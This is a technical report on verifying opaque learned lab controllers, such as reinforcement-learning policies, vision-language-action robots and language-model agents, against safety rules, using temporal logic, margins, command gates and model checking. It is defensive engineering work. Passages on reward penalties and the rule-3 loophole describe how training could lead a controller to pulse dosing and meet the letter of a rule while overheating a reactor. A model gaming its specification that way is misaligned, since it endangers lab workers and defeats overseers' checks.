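# Checking Opaque Learned Controllers against Safety Rules in Hazardous Laboratory Automation

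## Learned controllers, laboratory hazards and the meaning of "black box"

Laboratory automation is the use of machines for experimental work such as weighing, dosing, heating and measuring. The *SDL Futures Workshop Report* (2025) describes a self-driving laboratory as a suite of digital tools that make predictions and propose experiments, working with automated hardware that carries them out. The results guide the next choice of experiment. A program called a controller links the software to the hardware by sending commands to the pumps, heaters and robot arms. Engineers have traditionally written controllers by hand. A learned controller is instead trained on recorded data or by trial and error, and even the people who trained it usually cannot say why it sends one command rather than another.

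The safety of an opaque learned controller is hard to confirm. A safety rule is an explicit, machine-checkable statement of what must always or never happen, such as "the reactor must never exceed 80 °C." An engineer can read the code of a hand-written program and look for a path that breaks the rule, but a learned controller requires other evidence: proofs, test scenarios, searches for failures, estimated failure rates, monitors that block commands, or operating records. The value of this evidence depends heavily on what the controller outputs and on the equipment and chemistry it acts on, which control engineers call the plant.

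### The laboratory and its hazards

*PREVENT* (Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual equipment, which includes mobile robots, fixed robot arms and gantry devices that transfer, dispense and analyse chemicals. Central software assigns tasks to each machine, and a mobile robot can work this way for days. Most of these robots run open-loop, meaning they carry out the next step as if the last one had worked. Laser scanners keep a robot from driving into things and force sensors detect unexpected obstacles, but neither detects a dropped vial, a puddle on the floor or a vial in the wrong rack slot.

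Spills and broken glass can expose people to toxic substances or lead to fire. The lithium batteries in mobile robots can explode if a fire reaches them. *Chemist Eye*, a paper on a camera-based safety monitor for self-driving laboratories, lists robots colliding with people and causing contamination as further hazards. A liquid handler can also mix incompatible chemicals without any mechanical fault. For example, if it draws from the wrong bottle, it can add acid to bleach and release chlorine.

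Overheating is the hazard that depends most on a controller's timing. Many useful reactions give off heat, and a warmer mixture generally reacts faster and so releases heat faster. If cooling cannot keep up, the temperature rises faster and faster, which chemical engineers call thermal runaway. The Joint Research Centre's *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories* describes an accident at a reactor that lacked sufficient cooling capacity despite research findings dating back to 1989. Laboratory vessels are far smaller than industrial ones. This does not protect someone standing at the bench, but small quantities do limit the scale of most chemical incidents, according to *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of the technology and its policy implications.

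### Four kinds of learned controller

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller tries commands, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts itself to raise the total. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) trained such controllers for a simulated semi-batch polymerisation reactor, a vessel that takes in reagent gradually while the reaction runs. In the direct version, the controller receives the state of the plant, such as the masses in the vessel and the temperatures of its parts, and outputs three numbers: the feed rate, the temperature of the water entering the jacket, and the temperature of the cooling water entering an external heat exchanger.

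Some reinforcement-learned controllers have been tried outside simulation. Yewale, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Self-Optimization of Flow Chemistry*, trained one on a mathematical model of a small tubular reactor and then tested its chosen operating conditions in the laboratory. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes a staged handover at industrial scale. The controller was first trained on a simulator, then made recommendations that operators reviewed and typed in if they accepted them, and only then was given direct control.

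Imitation is the usual alternative for robots. Someone records many examples of a task, and training adjusts the controller (roboticists say "policy") until its movements match the recorded ones. In *RoboChemist*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2025) collected 400 samples of each basic task for a two-armed chemistry robot and trained several policies on them. One was ACT (action chunking with transformers), which outputs a short run of upcoming joint positions for both arms. On six of the seven basic tasks, ACT had the lowest success rate of the policies compared.

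A vision-language-action model also learns from demonstrations, but it starts from a large model of images and text, so it accepts written instructions. *LabVLA* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for laboratory work. The model takes camera images, the robot's current state and an instruction, such as pouring from one beaker into another. A second network then turns random noise, in ten small steps, into a block of continuous actions that the robot carries out.

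Another kind of learned controller is a language model that writes commands. *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun), a review of the literature up to September 2026, lists AutoLabs among the systems that connect language models to physical equipment for work such as translating procedures and running robots. In these systems, the language model outputs text, typically a protocol or a short program, which conventional software turns into device commands.

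Some of these outputs are easier to check than others. Software can immediately compare a feed rate with a limit. To check a list of joint positions, it needs a geometric model of the arm and the bench to calculate where the gripper will end up. A written protocol needs a parser, and a few lines of it may commit the laboratory to hours of work.

### Two kinds of opacity

A black box is a controller that people judge only by its inputs and outputs. This happens in two situations, which allow different methods of checking the controller.

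A controller can be a black box because its internals are out of reach. When a laboratory sends requests to a commercial language model over the internet, it receives only text. The supplier keeps the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. A controller sealed inside a purchased instrument can be just as inaccessible to its owner. The laboratory can still run the controller through scenarios, search for ones in which it breaks a rule (falsification), and estimate how often that happens. It can also install a gate, a separate program that passes, changes or blocks each command before the equipment receives it, and try to prove properties of the gate and the plant, which are under its control. But it cannot calculate anything from the weights, and without the supplier's cooperation it cannot be sure that today's model is the one it tested last month.

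In the second case, anyone can inspect the controller's internals, but doing so does not help much. Ren and colleagues link to LabVLA's code and model, so its roughly five billion weights are open to inspection, but no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "do not tip the beaker yet". Every method from the first case still works. An analyst can also freeze the exact version under test, use the network's gradients (how its outputs shift with small changes in its inputs) to steer a search towards failures, and, for small networks, calculate bounds on the output over a whole range of inputs. Such calculations are realistic for Brandner and Lucia's networks, which have two or three hidden layers of at most 50 units each, but LabVLA is too large for them.

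A language model that produces plain-language explanations can still be a black box, because an explanation is another output and need not describe the computation that produced the command. Kumar and colleagues do not accept a fluent rationale or the model's attention weights as sufficient evidence that a system understands a reaction mechanism, and the same caution applies to safety.

Designers can partly choose how opaque a learned controller is. In their main proposal, Brandner and Lucia kept an expert-style operating recipe and let reinforcement learning choose only its 14 settings, such as target temperatures and the slope of the feed ramp. An engineer can read those settings and see what the plant is about to do. At ENEOS, according to Control Global, the team trained the model further if its behaviour was difficult to explain.

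### A running example

This report compares the methods using a hypothetical half-litre reactor with a cooling jacket, a stirrer and a pump that doses reagent. A robot arm carries samples from the reactor to an analytical instrument with a door. A learned controller sets the dosing and cooling and commands the arm. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Heat capacity of the vessel and contents | 2 kJ/K |
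| Heat released by the reaction | 100 kJ per mole of dosed reagent |
| Heat removed at full cooling | 6 kJ/min |
| Maximum dosing rate | 0.10 mol/min |
| Temperature limit | 80 °C |

The temperature follows from a heat balance. If $r$ is the rate at which reagent reacts, in moles per minute, and $q$ is the rate of cooling, then

$$2\,\frac{dT}{dt} = 100\,r - q .$$

The equation assumes that the reaction is the only source of heat and that heat leaves only through the jacket, as Yewale and colleagues also assume for their reactor. Suppose the pump runs at its maximum, the reagent reacts the moment it arrives, and cooling is full. The reaction then releases 100 × 0.10 = 10 kJ/min, the jacket removes 6 kJ/min, and the remaining 4 kJ/min heats the vessel by 2 K/min. With full cooling, the temperature holds steady only when dosing drops to 0.06 mol/min. If cooling fails completely at full dosing,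 the vessel heats by 5 K/min.

The controller must obey four rules:

1. The reactor temperature never exceeds 80 °C.
2. The pump doses only while the stirrer runs.
3. Once the temperature is above 75 °C, dosing stops within 10 seconds.
4. The arm never moves into an instrument whose door is closed.

Engineers would translate these sentences into a formal notation before giving them to checking software, but the wording already shows how the rules interact. Rule 3 protects rule 1 by a wide margin only if the reagent reacts at once. In that case, a vessel warming at 2 K/min takes two and a half minutes to go from 75 °C to 80 °C, and it warms by only a third of a degree in the 10 seconds that rule 3 allows. In a slower reaction, unreacted reagent builds up in the vessel. One minute of full dosing adds 0.10 mol, which can release 10 kJ, enough to raise the temperature by 5 K if the heat comes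 out faster than the jacket can remove it. A controller could therefore stop dosing on time and still let the vessel exceed 80 °C. Rule 2 guards against a worse build-up. Two minutes of full dosing into an unstirred vessel leaves up to 0.20 mol unreacted, which can raise the temperature by up to 10 K when the stirrer restarts.

The controller may have no direct measurement of this unreacted reagent. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) uses a simulated polymerisation reactor in which the controller receives noisy readings of temperature and two concentrations, but none of the initiator or radical concentrations. Two plant states can then give a controller similar readings even though one is much closer to a violation.

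### Why a good average says little about rare violations

Reports on learned controllers usually give averages, such as mean reward, success rate or batch time. A safety rule must hold every time, and a controller can break it in several ways while still performing well on average.

Training itself can produce the gap. Brandner and Lucia note that designers using reinforcement learning for process control mostly handle limits by subtracting a penalty from the reward, so other gains can outweigh a violation. Suppose that running the example reactor close to 80 °C yields 1% more product per batch but breaks rule 1 in one batch out of 10,000, and that the penalty equals the product of 50 batches. The expected penalty is then 0.5% of a batch, half the gain, so training will favour the riskier behaviour.

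*Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Q-learning for Sample Efficient Experimentation* (2026) shows optimisation pushing a controller towards the limit in a simulated semi-batch reactor with a temperature ceiling of 420 K. Without a penalty, the best policy heats the reactor to about 560 K. With the penalty, the best policy keeps the temperature near the ceiling, where random variation in this reactor's reaction rates has its largest effect.

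The choice of denominator can also make violations look rarer than they are. Brandner and Lucia trained 288 direct controllers and ran each on 50 test batches. Only 58 finished every batch, and of those only two broke limits in less than 5% of the recorded states. The better of the two broke limits in 1.54% of states but averaged 6.32 violations per batch, which is the relevant figure for judging whether a batch will stay within its limits.

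Success scores for robots can also mislead, because a robot can complete a task while breaking the rules for doing it. Zhang and colleagues scored success and compliance separately over 20 trials per task. For picking up a glass rod, a failed grasp earned 0 for compliance, a grasp at the wrong place 0.5 and a correct one 1. The vision-language-action model π0, one of their baselines, succeeded in 40% of trials and averaged 0.2 for compliance, so all eight of its successful grasps must have been in the wrong place. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark of robotic laboratory tasks, reports a similar problem in weighing, where some vision-language-action policies successfully transferred the wrong weight. A GPT-driven system chose the right weight in all ten trials but completed only eight. An overall completion score would not distinguish wrong choices from failed execution, which call for different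 safeguards.

Averaging over tasks also hides differences between them. LabVLA's mean success rate in simulation was 71.1%, but its rate was 100% for pressing buttons and 43.3% for pouring liquid, where a failure can cause a spill.

The conditions that cause rare violations are often rare in training too. The review *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* notes that machine-learning models often perform well within the regimes they were trained on but extrapolate poorly to unexplored chemical territory, and that an autonomous agent's wrong decision can trigger hazardous conditions. A stuck valve or a cooling failure may never have occurred in training, and may not occur in an ordinary test either. Brandner and Lucia's recipe-based controllers broke no limits in their 50 test batches, a clearly better result than that of the direct controllers. But a controller with an independent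 1% chance of breaking a limit in each batch would still complete 50 batches without a violation about 60% of the time.

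## Turning laboratory safety rules into checkable statements

Counting violations, as Brandner and Lucia did over 50 test batches, only works if software can determine whether a batch broke a rule. The rule "dosing stops within 10 seconds" is too vague for software to check because it doesn't specify which signal shows that dosing has stopped, when the 10 seconds begin, or whether the pump may start again. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note that natural language is highly expressive, but engineers often prefer formal languages because they reduce ambiguity and let software score a recorded run numerically.

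Most laboratory rules can be written in one of two forms. The first is a condition on a command, which states what must be true before or after the equipment carries out one instruction. The second is a formula over measurements, which restricts how temperatures, speeds and positions may vary over a whole run.

### Conditions on commands

A precondition must hold before a command runs, and a postcondition must hold after it finishes. Rule 4 of the example reactor forbids the arm from moving into an instrument whose door is closed, so it is naturally a precondition. The door sensor must read "open" before the command "move arm into analyser" runs. A suitable postcondition for this command is that the arm's measured position is inside the analyser and the gripper still holds the vial.

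Software can check the precondition by reading one sensor, without any information about how the controller chose the command, so this form of rule is convenient for black-box controllers. RABIT, a checking tool for laboratory robot arms, keeps a rulebase of such preconditions.

Postconditions matter because a device can accept a command without carrying it out. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an interface that distinguishes three device replies. "Accepted" means the command has entered the device's queue, "completed" means its completion condition holds, and "failed" means the device cannot finish it. Suppose the controller sends "open door" and then "move arm into analyser". Software that treats acceptance as completion would let the arm drive into a door that is still closed. The proposed interface also checks units, permitted ranges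 and whether another task has reserved the device. The team has built the basic control software but has not yet completed systematic hardware and safety tests.

A precondition covers only the moment of the check. The door may swing shut while the arm is moving, and a stirrer that was running when dosing began may stall a minute later. Rule 1, the 80 °C limit, has no natural precondition, since the temperature depends on everything the controller has done over the past several minutes.

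### Formulas over measurements

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about measured quantities over time. According to *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016), it began as an extension of Metric Interval Temporal Logic to real-valued signals in continuous time. Its simplest statements are inequalities such as $T \le 80$. More complex rules are built from these using "not", "and", "or" and "implies", along with the time symbols $\Box$, which means "always", and $\Diamond$, which means "at some point". A subscript gives a time window, so $\Diamond_{[0,10]}$ means "at some point in the next 10 seconds".

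For the example reactor, let $T$ be the temperature in °C, $u$ the dosing rate, $\omega$ the stirrer speed, and $\omega_{\min}$ the lowest speed that counts as stirring. The four rules then become:

| Rule | Condition on a command | Formula over measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Temperature limit | None | $\Box\,(T \le 80)$ |
| 2. Dose only while stirring | Before "start dosing", the stirrer is running | $\Box\,(u > 0 \rightarrow \omega \ge \omega_{\min})$ |
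| 3. Stop dosing above 75 °C | None | $\Box\,(\Box_{[0,10]}(T > 75) \rightarrow \Diamond_{[10,10]}(u = 0))$ |
| 4. No entry through a closed door | Before "move arm into instrument", the door is open | $\Box\,(\text{arm inside} \rightarrow \text{door open})$ |

Rules 2 and 4 benefit from both forms, because the precondition blocks an unsafe command before it starts and the formula detects a stirrer or door that changes state afterwards.

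The formula for rule 3 requires the pump to be off whenever the temperature has stayed above 75 °C for the previous 10 seconds. A more obvious translation, $\Box\,(T > 75 \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,10]}(u = 0))$, requires only that the pump be off at some moment in the 10 seconds after any time the temperature is above 75 °C. A pump that repeatedly runs for nine seconds and pauses for one always satisfies it. That pattern delivers 0.09 mol/min on average, so the reaction releases 9 kJ/min if the reagent reacts at once. Full cooling removes only 6 kJ/min, so the vessel warms by 1.5 K/min and goes from 75 °C to 80 °C in 3 minutes and 20 seconds without violating the formula. Training that rewarded fast dosing and penalised only violations of this formula could easily produce such pulsing.

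Software can evaluate a formula on the recorded trace after a run. Evaluating it during the run is harder, because the formula's time window may extend into the future.

### The margin

A formula gives a yes or a no, but engineers usually also want to know how close a run came to breaking the rule. The margin measures this. Researchers call it "robustness", which is confusing because the margin describes one trace, not how well the controller withstands disturbances.

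*Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the standard definitions of these margins. The margin of "$v$ is at most $c$" is $c - v$. When two conditions are joined by "and", the combined margin is the smaller of the two, and when they are joined by "or", it is the larger. "Not" reverses the sign. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) explains that "always" works like "and" applied across all the time steps, so its margin is the smallest margin at any step.

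Suppose the example reactor gives readings of 62, 71, 78 and 76 °C. Against the limit of 80 °C, the margin of rule 1 is

$$\min(80-62,\; 80-71,\; 80-78,\; 80-76) = \min(18,\, 9,\, 2,\, 4) = 2\ \text{K}.$$

A positive margin implies that the trace kept the rule, and a negative margin implies that the trace broke it. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) calls this property soundness. If the margin is exactly zero, the trace may have either kept or broken the rule.

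The margin depends only on the worst reading, so a batch that reached 78 °C once has the same margin as one that stayed there for an hour. It is also calculated only from the readings, and the vessel may have been hotter between them. Suppose the four readings were five minutes apart and the controller ignored rule 3. After the reading of 78 °C, it could have dosed at the maximum rate for 2.6 minutes. If the reagent reacts at once, this would warm the vessel by 5.2 K, to a peak of 83.2 °C. Full cooling without dosing lowers the temperature by 3 K/min, so the vessel would then cool by 7.2 K in the remaining 2.4 minutes, and the next reading would be the recorded 76 °C. A margin of 2 K therefore supports a claim about the real temperature only if the readings are frequent enough to rule out such a peak.

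Combining rules about different quantities raises a problem of units. Suppose the robot arm also has a contact-force limit of 20 N and touches a vial with 15 N while the reactor is at 78 °C. The margins are 5 N and 2 K. Taking the smaller number makes temperature look more urgent, but if the software recorded force in kilonewtons, the force margin would be 0.005 and force would look more urgent, even though conditions in the laboratory were the same.

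Zhang and colleagues remove this dependence by dividing each margin by a fixed scale in the same unit before taking the minimum. Their laboratory formula combines limits on temperature, contact force and the clearance between the robot and protected glassware. If an engineer chose scales of 5 K and 20 N in the example, the scaled margins would be 2/5 = 0.4 for temperature and 5/20 = 0.25 for force. Force would then be closer to its limit, whichever units the software uses.

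The same problem can arise inside a single rule, such as Rule 3, which mixes a temperature with a dosing rate. The "implies" in its formula means "either the temperature did not stay above 75 °C, or the pump is off", so the rule's margin is the larger of the margins for those two conditions. If the reactor stays at 78 °C for well over 10 seconds with the pump at full speed, the two margins are −3 (in kelvin) and −0.10 (in mol/min). The result is −0.10, which looks like a small violation even though the pump never slowed down.

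Scaling never changes whether a rule is broken, because dividing the margin by a positive number keeps its sign. It can change which rule appears closest to failure, which matters when a program uses the margin to guide a search for violations. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate the margin, and that normalising them requires ranges that engineers may not know in advance.

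### A rule that is kept while danger grows

A large margin indicates safety only if the rule limits the right quantity. Suppose the example reactor is at 70 °C, has never been warmer, and contains 0.3 mol of unreacted reagent. The margin of rule 1 is then 10 K. The reagent can still release 100 × 0.3 = 30 kJ, which would warm the vessel and its contents by 15 K, since their heat capacity is 2 kJ/K. If cooling fails now, the temperature will reach 85 °C and violate the rule, even if the pump stops immediately.

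A better rule limits the temperature that the vessel would reach if cooling failed. With $n$ moles of unreacted reagent, the remaining reaction can add $100n/2 = 50n$ kelvin. The cooling-failure temperature is therefore

$$T_{\mathrm{cf}} = T + 50\,n ,$$

and the better rule is $\Box\,(T + 50n \le 80)$. At 70 °C it allows at most 0.2 mol of unreacted reagent. In the case above, its margin is 80 − 85 = −5 K, so it reports a violation while rule 1 still has 10 K to spare.

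This rule is also easier to enforce, because $T_{\mathrm{cf}}$ does not depend on how quickly the reagent reacts. If $r$ is the reaction rate and $q$ the rate of cooling, the temperature changes at a rate of $50r - q/2$, and the amount of unreacted reagent changes at a rate of $u - r$. Combining them gives

$$\frac{dT_{\mathrm{cf}}}{dt} = \left(50r - \frac{q}{2}\right) + 50\,(u - r) = 50u - \frac{q}{2}.$$

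The reaction rate cancels, so at full dosing and full cooling $T_{\mathrm{cf}}$ rises by 2 K/min even if the reaction has not started and the thermometer shows nothing unusual. With the pump off, $T_{\mathrm{cf}}$ cannot rise, even without cooling. If the controller keeps $T_{\mathrm{cf}}$ below 80 °C and the pump stops the instant cooling fails, the reactor temperature in this model will never exceed 80 °C. A pump that takes 10 seconds to stop adds another 0.017 mol, which raises $T_{\mathrm{cf}}$ by about 0.8 K, so a limit of 79 °C would be safer.

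Reactor engineers already use limits of this kind. Tan, Mitsos and Cramer (2026), in *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, restrict the "adiabatic temperature", the highest temperature their simulated reactor could reach if cooling failed completely. Brandner and Lucia restrict both this and the ordinary reactor temperature. Zhou and Matias (2026), in *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors*, calculate the adiabatic temperature from whichever of two reactants will run out first. In their simplified benchmark, the reactor ran at a constant 350 K, 47 K below the limit of 397 K, but its adiabatic temperature peaked at 396.05 K, less than 1 K below the limit. An operator watching only the reactor temperature would have thought the batch was very safe.

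*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, similarly distinguishes states that satisfy all the limits from states in which the system can be guaranteed to keep satisfying them. The vessel at 70 °C with 0.3 mol of unreacted reagent satisfies the limits, but it cannot be guaranteed to keep satisfying them if the cooling fails.

The main difficulty is that software usually has to estimate $n$, because plants do not generally measure composition during a batch, as Zhou and Matias note. One method uses a heat balance. If the example batch starts at temperature $T_0$ with no reagent, and the pump has added $D$ moles while the jacket removed $Q$ kilojoules, then $T_{\mathrm{cf}} = T_0 + 50D - Q/2$. For a batch that started at 60 °C, received 1.0 mol and lost 80 kJ to the jacket, the estimate is 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 °C. If the heat measurement reads 5% too high, the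 true value is about 72 °C, and the error will grow as $Q$ increases.

Wrong chemical constants can do more damage. Zhou and Matias tested a controller that predicted the plant's behaviour using fixed values for the heat of reaction and the heat transfer to the jacket. In ten simulated batches, the actual heat of reaction was 20% higher than the controller's value and the actual heat transfer was 20% lower. All ten reached the emergency trip temperature. A version that kept re-estimating both values from measurements completed all ten within its limits. In the example reactor, 20% more heat would turn the 15 K rise from 0.3 mol into 18 K.

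A sensible rule therefore allows for error in the estimate. Tan and colleagues do this with chance constraints, which require the controller to stay within a limit with a stated probability, given the uncertainty in its model. Their method assumes that sensors can measure every state of the plant, with some noise, so it does not handle quantities that no sensor measures.

### Where the rules come from

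The cooling-failure rule came from asking what would happen if the cooling stopped. Hazard analysis means asking such questions systematically. One method is HAZOP (hazard and operability study). *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes it as a structured, team-based brainstorming technique from the 1960s. The team goes through the process part by part and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each quantity. For the example reactor, "no stirring" leads to rule 2, and "no cooling" leads to the limit on $T_{\mathrm{cf}}$.

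STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) concentrates on commands. The same study explains that it looks for unsafe interactions between components that each work correctly, which older methods can miss because they were designed around broken parts. This suits learned controllers, since a pump and a neural network may both work exactly as built and still overheat a vessel. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) sets out the four stages:

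1. The analysts list the losses they want to avoid, such as a burn, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a reactor above 80 °C.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what sends each command and what feedback comes back. A controller in this diagram can be a person, a team, a program or a language-model agent.
3. They ask how each command could become unsafe, for example by coming at the wrong time or lasting too long.
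4. They work out what could cause each unsafe command.

Applied to the example reactor, the third stage gives results like these:

| Command | How it becomes unsafe | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start dosing | The stirrer is off | Rule 2 |
| Stop dosing | It comes too late above 75 °C | Rule 3 |
| Continue dosing | Reagent arrives faster than it reacts | $T + 50n \le 80$ |
| Start stirrer | Reagent has built up in the unstirred vessel | Restart only if $T + 50n \le 80$ |

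The original four rules did not cover the last case. Two minutes of dosing without stirring can leave 0.20 mol behind, and with that amount present, the stirrer should restart only if the temperature is at most 70 °C.

A hazard can often be turned into a rule by inverting it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) rewrites each hazard as a state the system must not enter, then adds "if-then" constraints for how the system must respond if it does. Rule 3 already supplies part of that response for a reactor above 80 °C, because it keeps the pump off above 75 °C, but none of the four rules calls for full cooling or an alarm. Each rule also keeps a link to the hazard and loss behind it, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025). The link helps when someone later wants to relax a rule and needs to know why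 it exists.

*RL-STPA* (2026) argues that analysts must reinterpret the steps for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Analysts can identify unsafe commands without inspecting the controller, because this mostly requires knowledge of the plant. Explaining why an opaque controller would send an unsafe command is much harder, because there is no readable code to inspect.

No method can show that the resulting list of rules is complete, partly because the analysis takes so much work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and the number of items to analyse can grow exponentially. A laboratory with ten commands, four ways for each to become unsafe and five on-or-off plant conditions has 10 × 4 × 2⁵ = 1,280 cases. Five more conditions raise that to 40,960.

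Even with unlimited time, analysts could check that their rules cover every hazard in a model of the laboratory, but not that the model contains every hazard. The example reactor has no pressure sensor. If an unexpected side reaction produced gas in the closed vessel, the vessel could burst at 60 °C while all four rules were satisfied. The trace might match that of a harmless batch in every recorded quantity, and then no formula over those quantities could distinguish the two batches.

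Self-driving laboratories make this harder because they keep changing the experiment, and a list that was adequate for one reagent may miss the main hazard of the next. *Safe-SDL* notes that a trained chemist recognises the signs of a runaway reaction from experience, but when software makes the decisions, designers must write that knowledge into the system explicitly. Zhang and colleagues rely on separate controls and human approval for chemical, pressure and biological hazards that their formula does not cover.

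### Ambiguous, conflicting and mistranslated rules

Even a rule that everyone accepts can be hard to state precisely. Rule 2 allows dosing only "while the stirrer runs", which could refer to the command sent to the motor, the current it draws or the speed of the shaft. All three may look normal even if the paddle has come off. The formula for rule 3 restarts its count whenever the temperature drops to 75 °C, so the pump never has to stop if the temperature dips to that level every nine seconds. Whether this is acceptable depends on the chemistry, so someone who knows the reaction has to decide.

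Rules can also contradict each other. Suppose a laboratory adds two sensible rules to the example. One requires the stirrer to stop while the arm draws a sample from the vessel, and the other requires it to run while unreacted reagent remains. Drawing a sample during a reaction then breaks one of the rules whether or not the stirrer is running. If both rules are written in formal notation, software can search for states in which no command satisfies both. The engineers still have to choose a remedy, such as allowing sampling only after the reaction has finished.

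Such conflicts are easier to overlook when rules are written in prose. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, discusses the constitution of 58 principles used in Constitutional AI, a method for training language models. It points out that two principles may conflict, and that because the principles have no formal meaning, the model cannot prove that it complies with any of them.

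Language models could make formulas easier to write by translating ordinary sentences into them. The review finds that over 90% of their translations into linear temporal logic, a relative of signal temporal logic, are grammatically well formed. The models are much less reliable at preserving meaning. On the Planetarium benchmark, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a language for automated planners. Its output was valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases but had the correct meaning in only 24.8%. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2% for correct meaning.

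These percentages are weak evidence about laboratory rules today. They come from one benchmark, they concern planning problems rather than safety formulas, and GPT-4o is several model generations old. Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating, meaning further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. But their concern about false assurance does not depend on the exact numbers. If a formula has the wrong meaning, a checker can correctly report no violations while the controller breaks the rule that people had in mind. The loophole in rule 3 is an example, since both versions are grammatically valid but only one forbids pulsed dosing.

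Some translation tools ask the user to clarify ambiguous requirements, and others break a long requirement into simpler parts. Both approaches reduce errors, but the review found no study where fewer than 10% of translations had the wrong meaning across open-ended tasks. Engineers can also test a translation before relying on it by running the formula on a few short traces whose verdicts they know. For rule 3, one trace should have the temperature at 78 °C and the pump pausing for one second in every ten. If the formula accepts that trace, the translation is wrong.

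## What can be proved about a controller nobody can read

Checking recorded traces against a formula shows whether the rule held in those runs. A proof covers every run that satisfies its assumptions, including runs nobody has tried.

Engineers can use proofs to check safety even when they cannot read the controller. They can prove that the equipment stays safe whatever the controller commands. They can also test the controller, build a simple model of it from the results, and prove that the model follows the safety rules. If they have the neural network's weights, they can calculate limits on its outputs.

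### Proofs that allow any command

Suppose a gate sits between the controller and the example reactor, whose figures are all illustrative. The gate's software records whether each of eight conditions holds: the stirrer is running, the pump is dosing, the cooling water is flowing, the temperature is above 75 °C, the cooling-failure temperature is within its limit, the instrument door is open, the arm is inside the instrument, and the gripper holds a vial. The controller has twelve commands, which start and stop the pump and the stirrer, open and close the door and the gripper, move the arm in and out, and switch the cooling between normal and full.

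Eight true-or-false facts have 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and pairing each with each of the 12 commands gives 3,072 cases. A model checker, a program that searches a finite model for rule violations, can check them all in well under a second. For each case, it looks up whether the gate passes the command and whether the resulting state breaks a rule. If no case breaks a rule and the equipment starts in a permitted state, then no sequence of commands can break one, however long it is, because the first violation would have to be one of the 3,072 cases. This holds however the controller chooses its commands, so it applies equally to a small neural network, a commercial language model and a random-number generator.

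The check also finds mistakes in the gate. The obvious gate for rules 2 and 4 has two preconditions: the stirrer must be running before dosing starts, and the door must be open before the arm moves in. Rules 2 and 4 permit 144 of the 256 states, so there are 144 × 12 = 1,728 cases to check. The gate fails in 96 of them. In 48, the controller stops the stirrer while the pump is dosing, and in the other 48 it closes the door on the arm. Adding two more preconditions fixes both problems.

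Blocking commands is not always enough, because a controller can break rule 3 by sending nothing and letting the pump run on. A stirrer can also stall without any command. The model therefore has to include events that no command causes, and the gate has to be able to stop the pump itself. Even then, rule 2 is too strict to prove, since a pump takes time to stop after a stall. Engineers would have to settle for a rule such as "dosing stops within 10 seconds of the stirrer stopping".

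Temperature takes infinitely many values, so the proof uses an inequality instead of a table of cases. By the earlier heat balance, the cooling-failure temperature $T_{\mathrm{cf}}$ cannot rise faster than 50 × 0.10 = 5 K/min, even with no cooling. Suppose the gate decides every 10 seconds whether dosing may continue, and the pump takes up to 10 seconds to stop. At most 20 seconds of dosing can then follow a favourable reading, which raises $T_{\mathrm{cf}}$ by at most 1.7 K. If the gate allows dosing only while $T_{\mathrm{cf}}$ is at or below 78.3 °C, the reactor stays at or below 80 °C whatever the controller does. *Safe-SDL* proposes a more general tool, the control barrier function, which limits how quickly a system may approach the edge of its safe region.

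These proofs are about the recorded facts, which can be false. If the log shows the instrument door as closed when it is open, the gate lets the arm sweep across the front of the instrument and hit the door. If the log shows the door as open when it is closed, the gate sends the arm into it. The model checker's result is still correct in both cases, but it no longer describes the laboratory. *Safe-SDL* lists sensor failures that corrupt the software's picture of the laboratory among the main risks of integrating these systems. It also warns that conditions can drift between when a command is sent and when the equipment finishes carrying it out.

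Engineers can put some of these errors into the model. Allowing any one of the eight facts to be wrong gives 256 × 8 × 12 = 24,576 cases, still few enough to check easily. The check will now fail, for example when the stirrer sensor is stuck on "running" and the controller starts the pump, but the failures show which sensors safety depends on. Adding an independent second sensor for each of those facts supports a weaker but more realistic result, that no single sensor fault can lead to a violation.

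### Black-box checking

A laboratory cannot always insert a gate between a controller and the equipment it operates. A purchased instrument, for example, may contain a controller wired directly to its pump. Even where a gate is possible, a laboratory may want to know whether the controller would follow the rules without it, so that the gate is not the only protection.

Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999), in *Black Box Checking*, considered a user who has to accept or reject a system without seeing its design. Their method treats the system as a finite-state machine, meaning something that is always in one of a limited number of internal states and moves between them according to its inputs. It has four steps:

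1. A learning algorithm sends sequences of inputs to the controller, observes the responses, and builds the smallest machine that explains them.
2. A model checker searches this machine for a sequence that breaks a rule.
3. If it finds one, the tester tries the sequence on the real controller. If the real controller breaks the rule too, the violation is genuine. Otherwise the model was wrong, and the learning algorithm uses the sequence to correct it.
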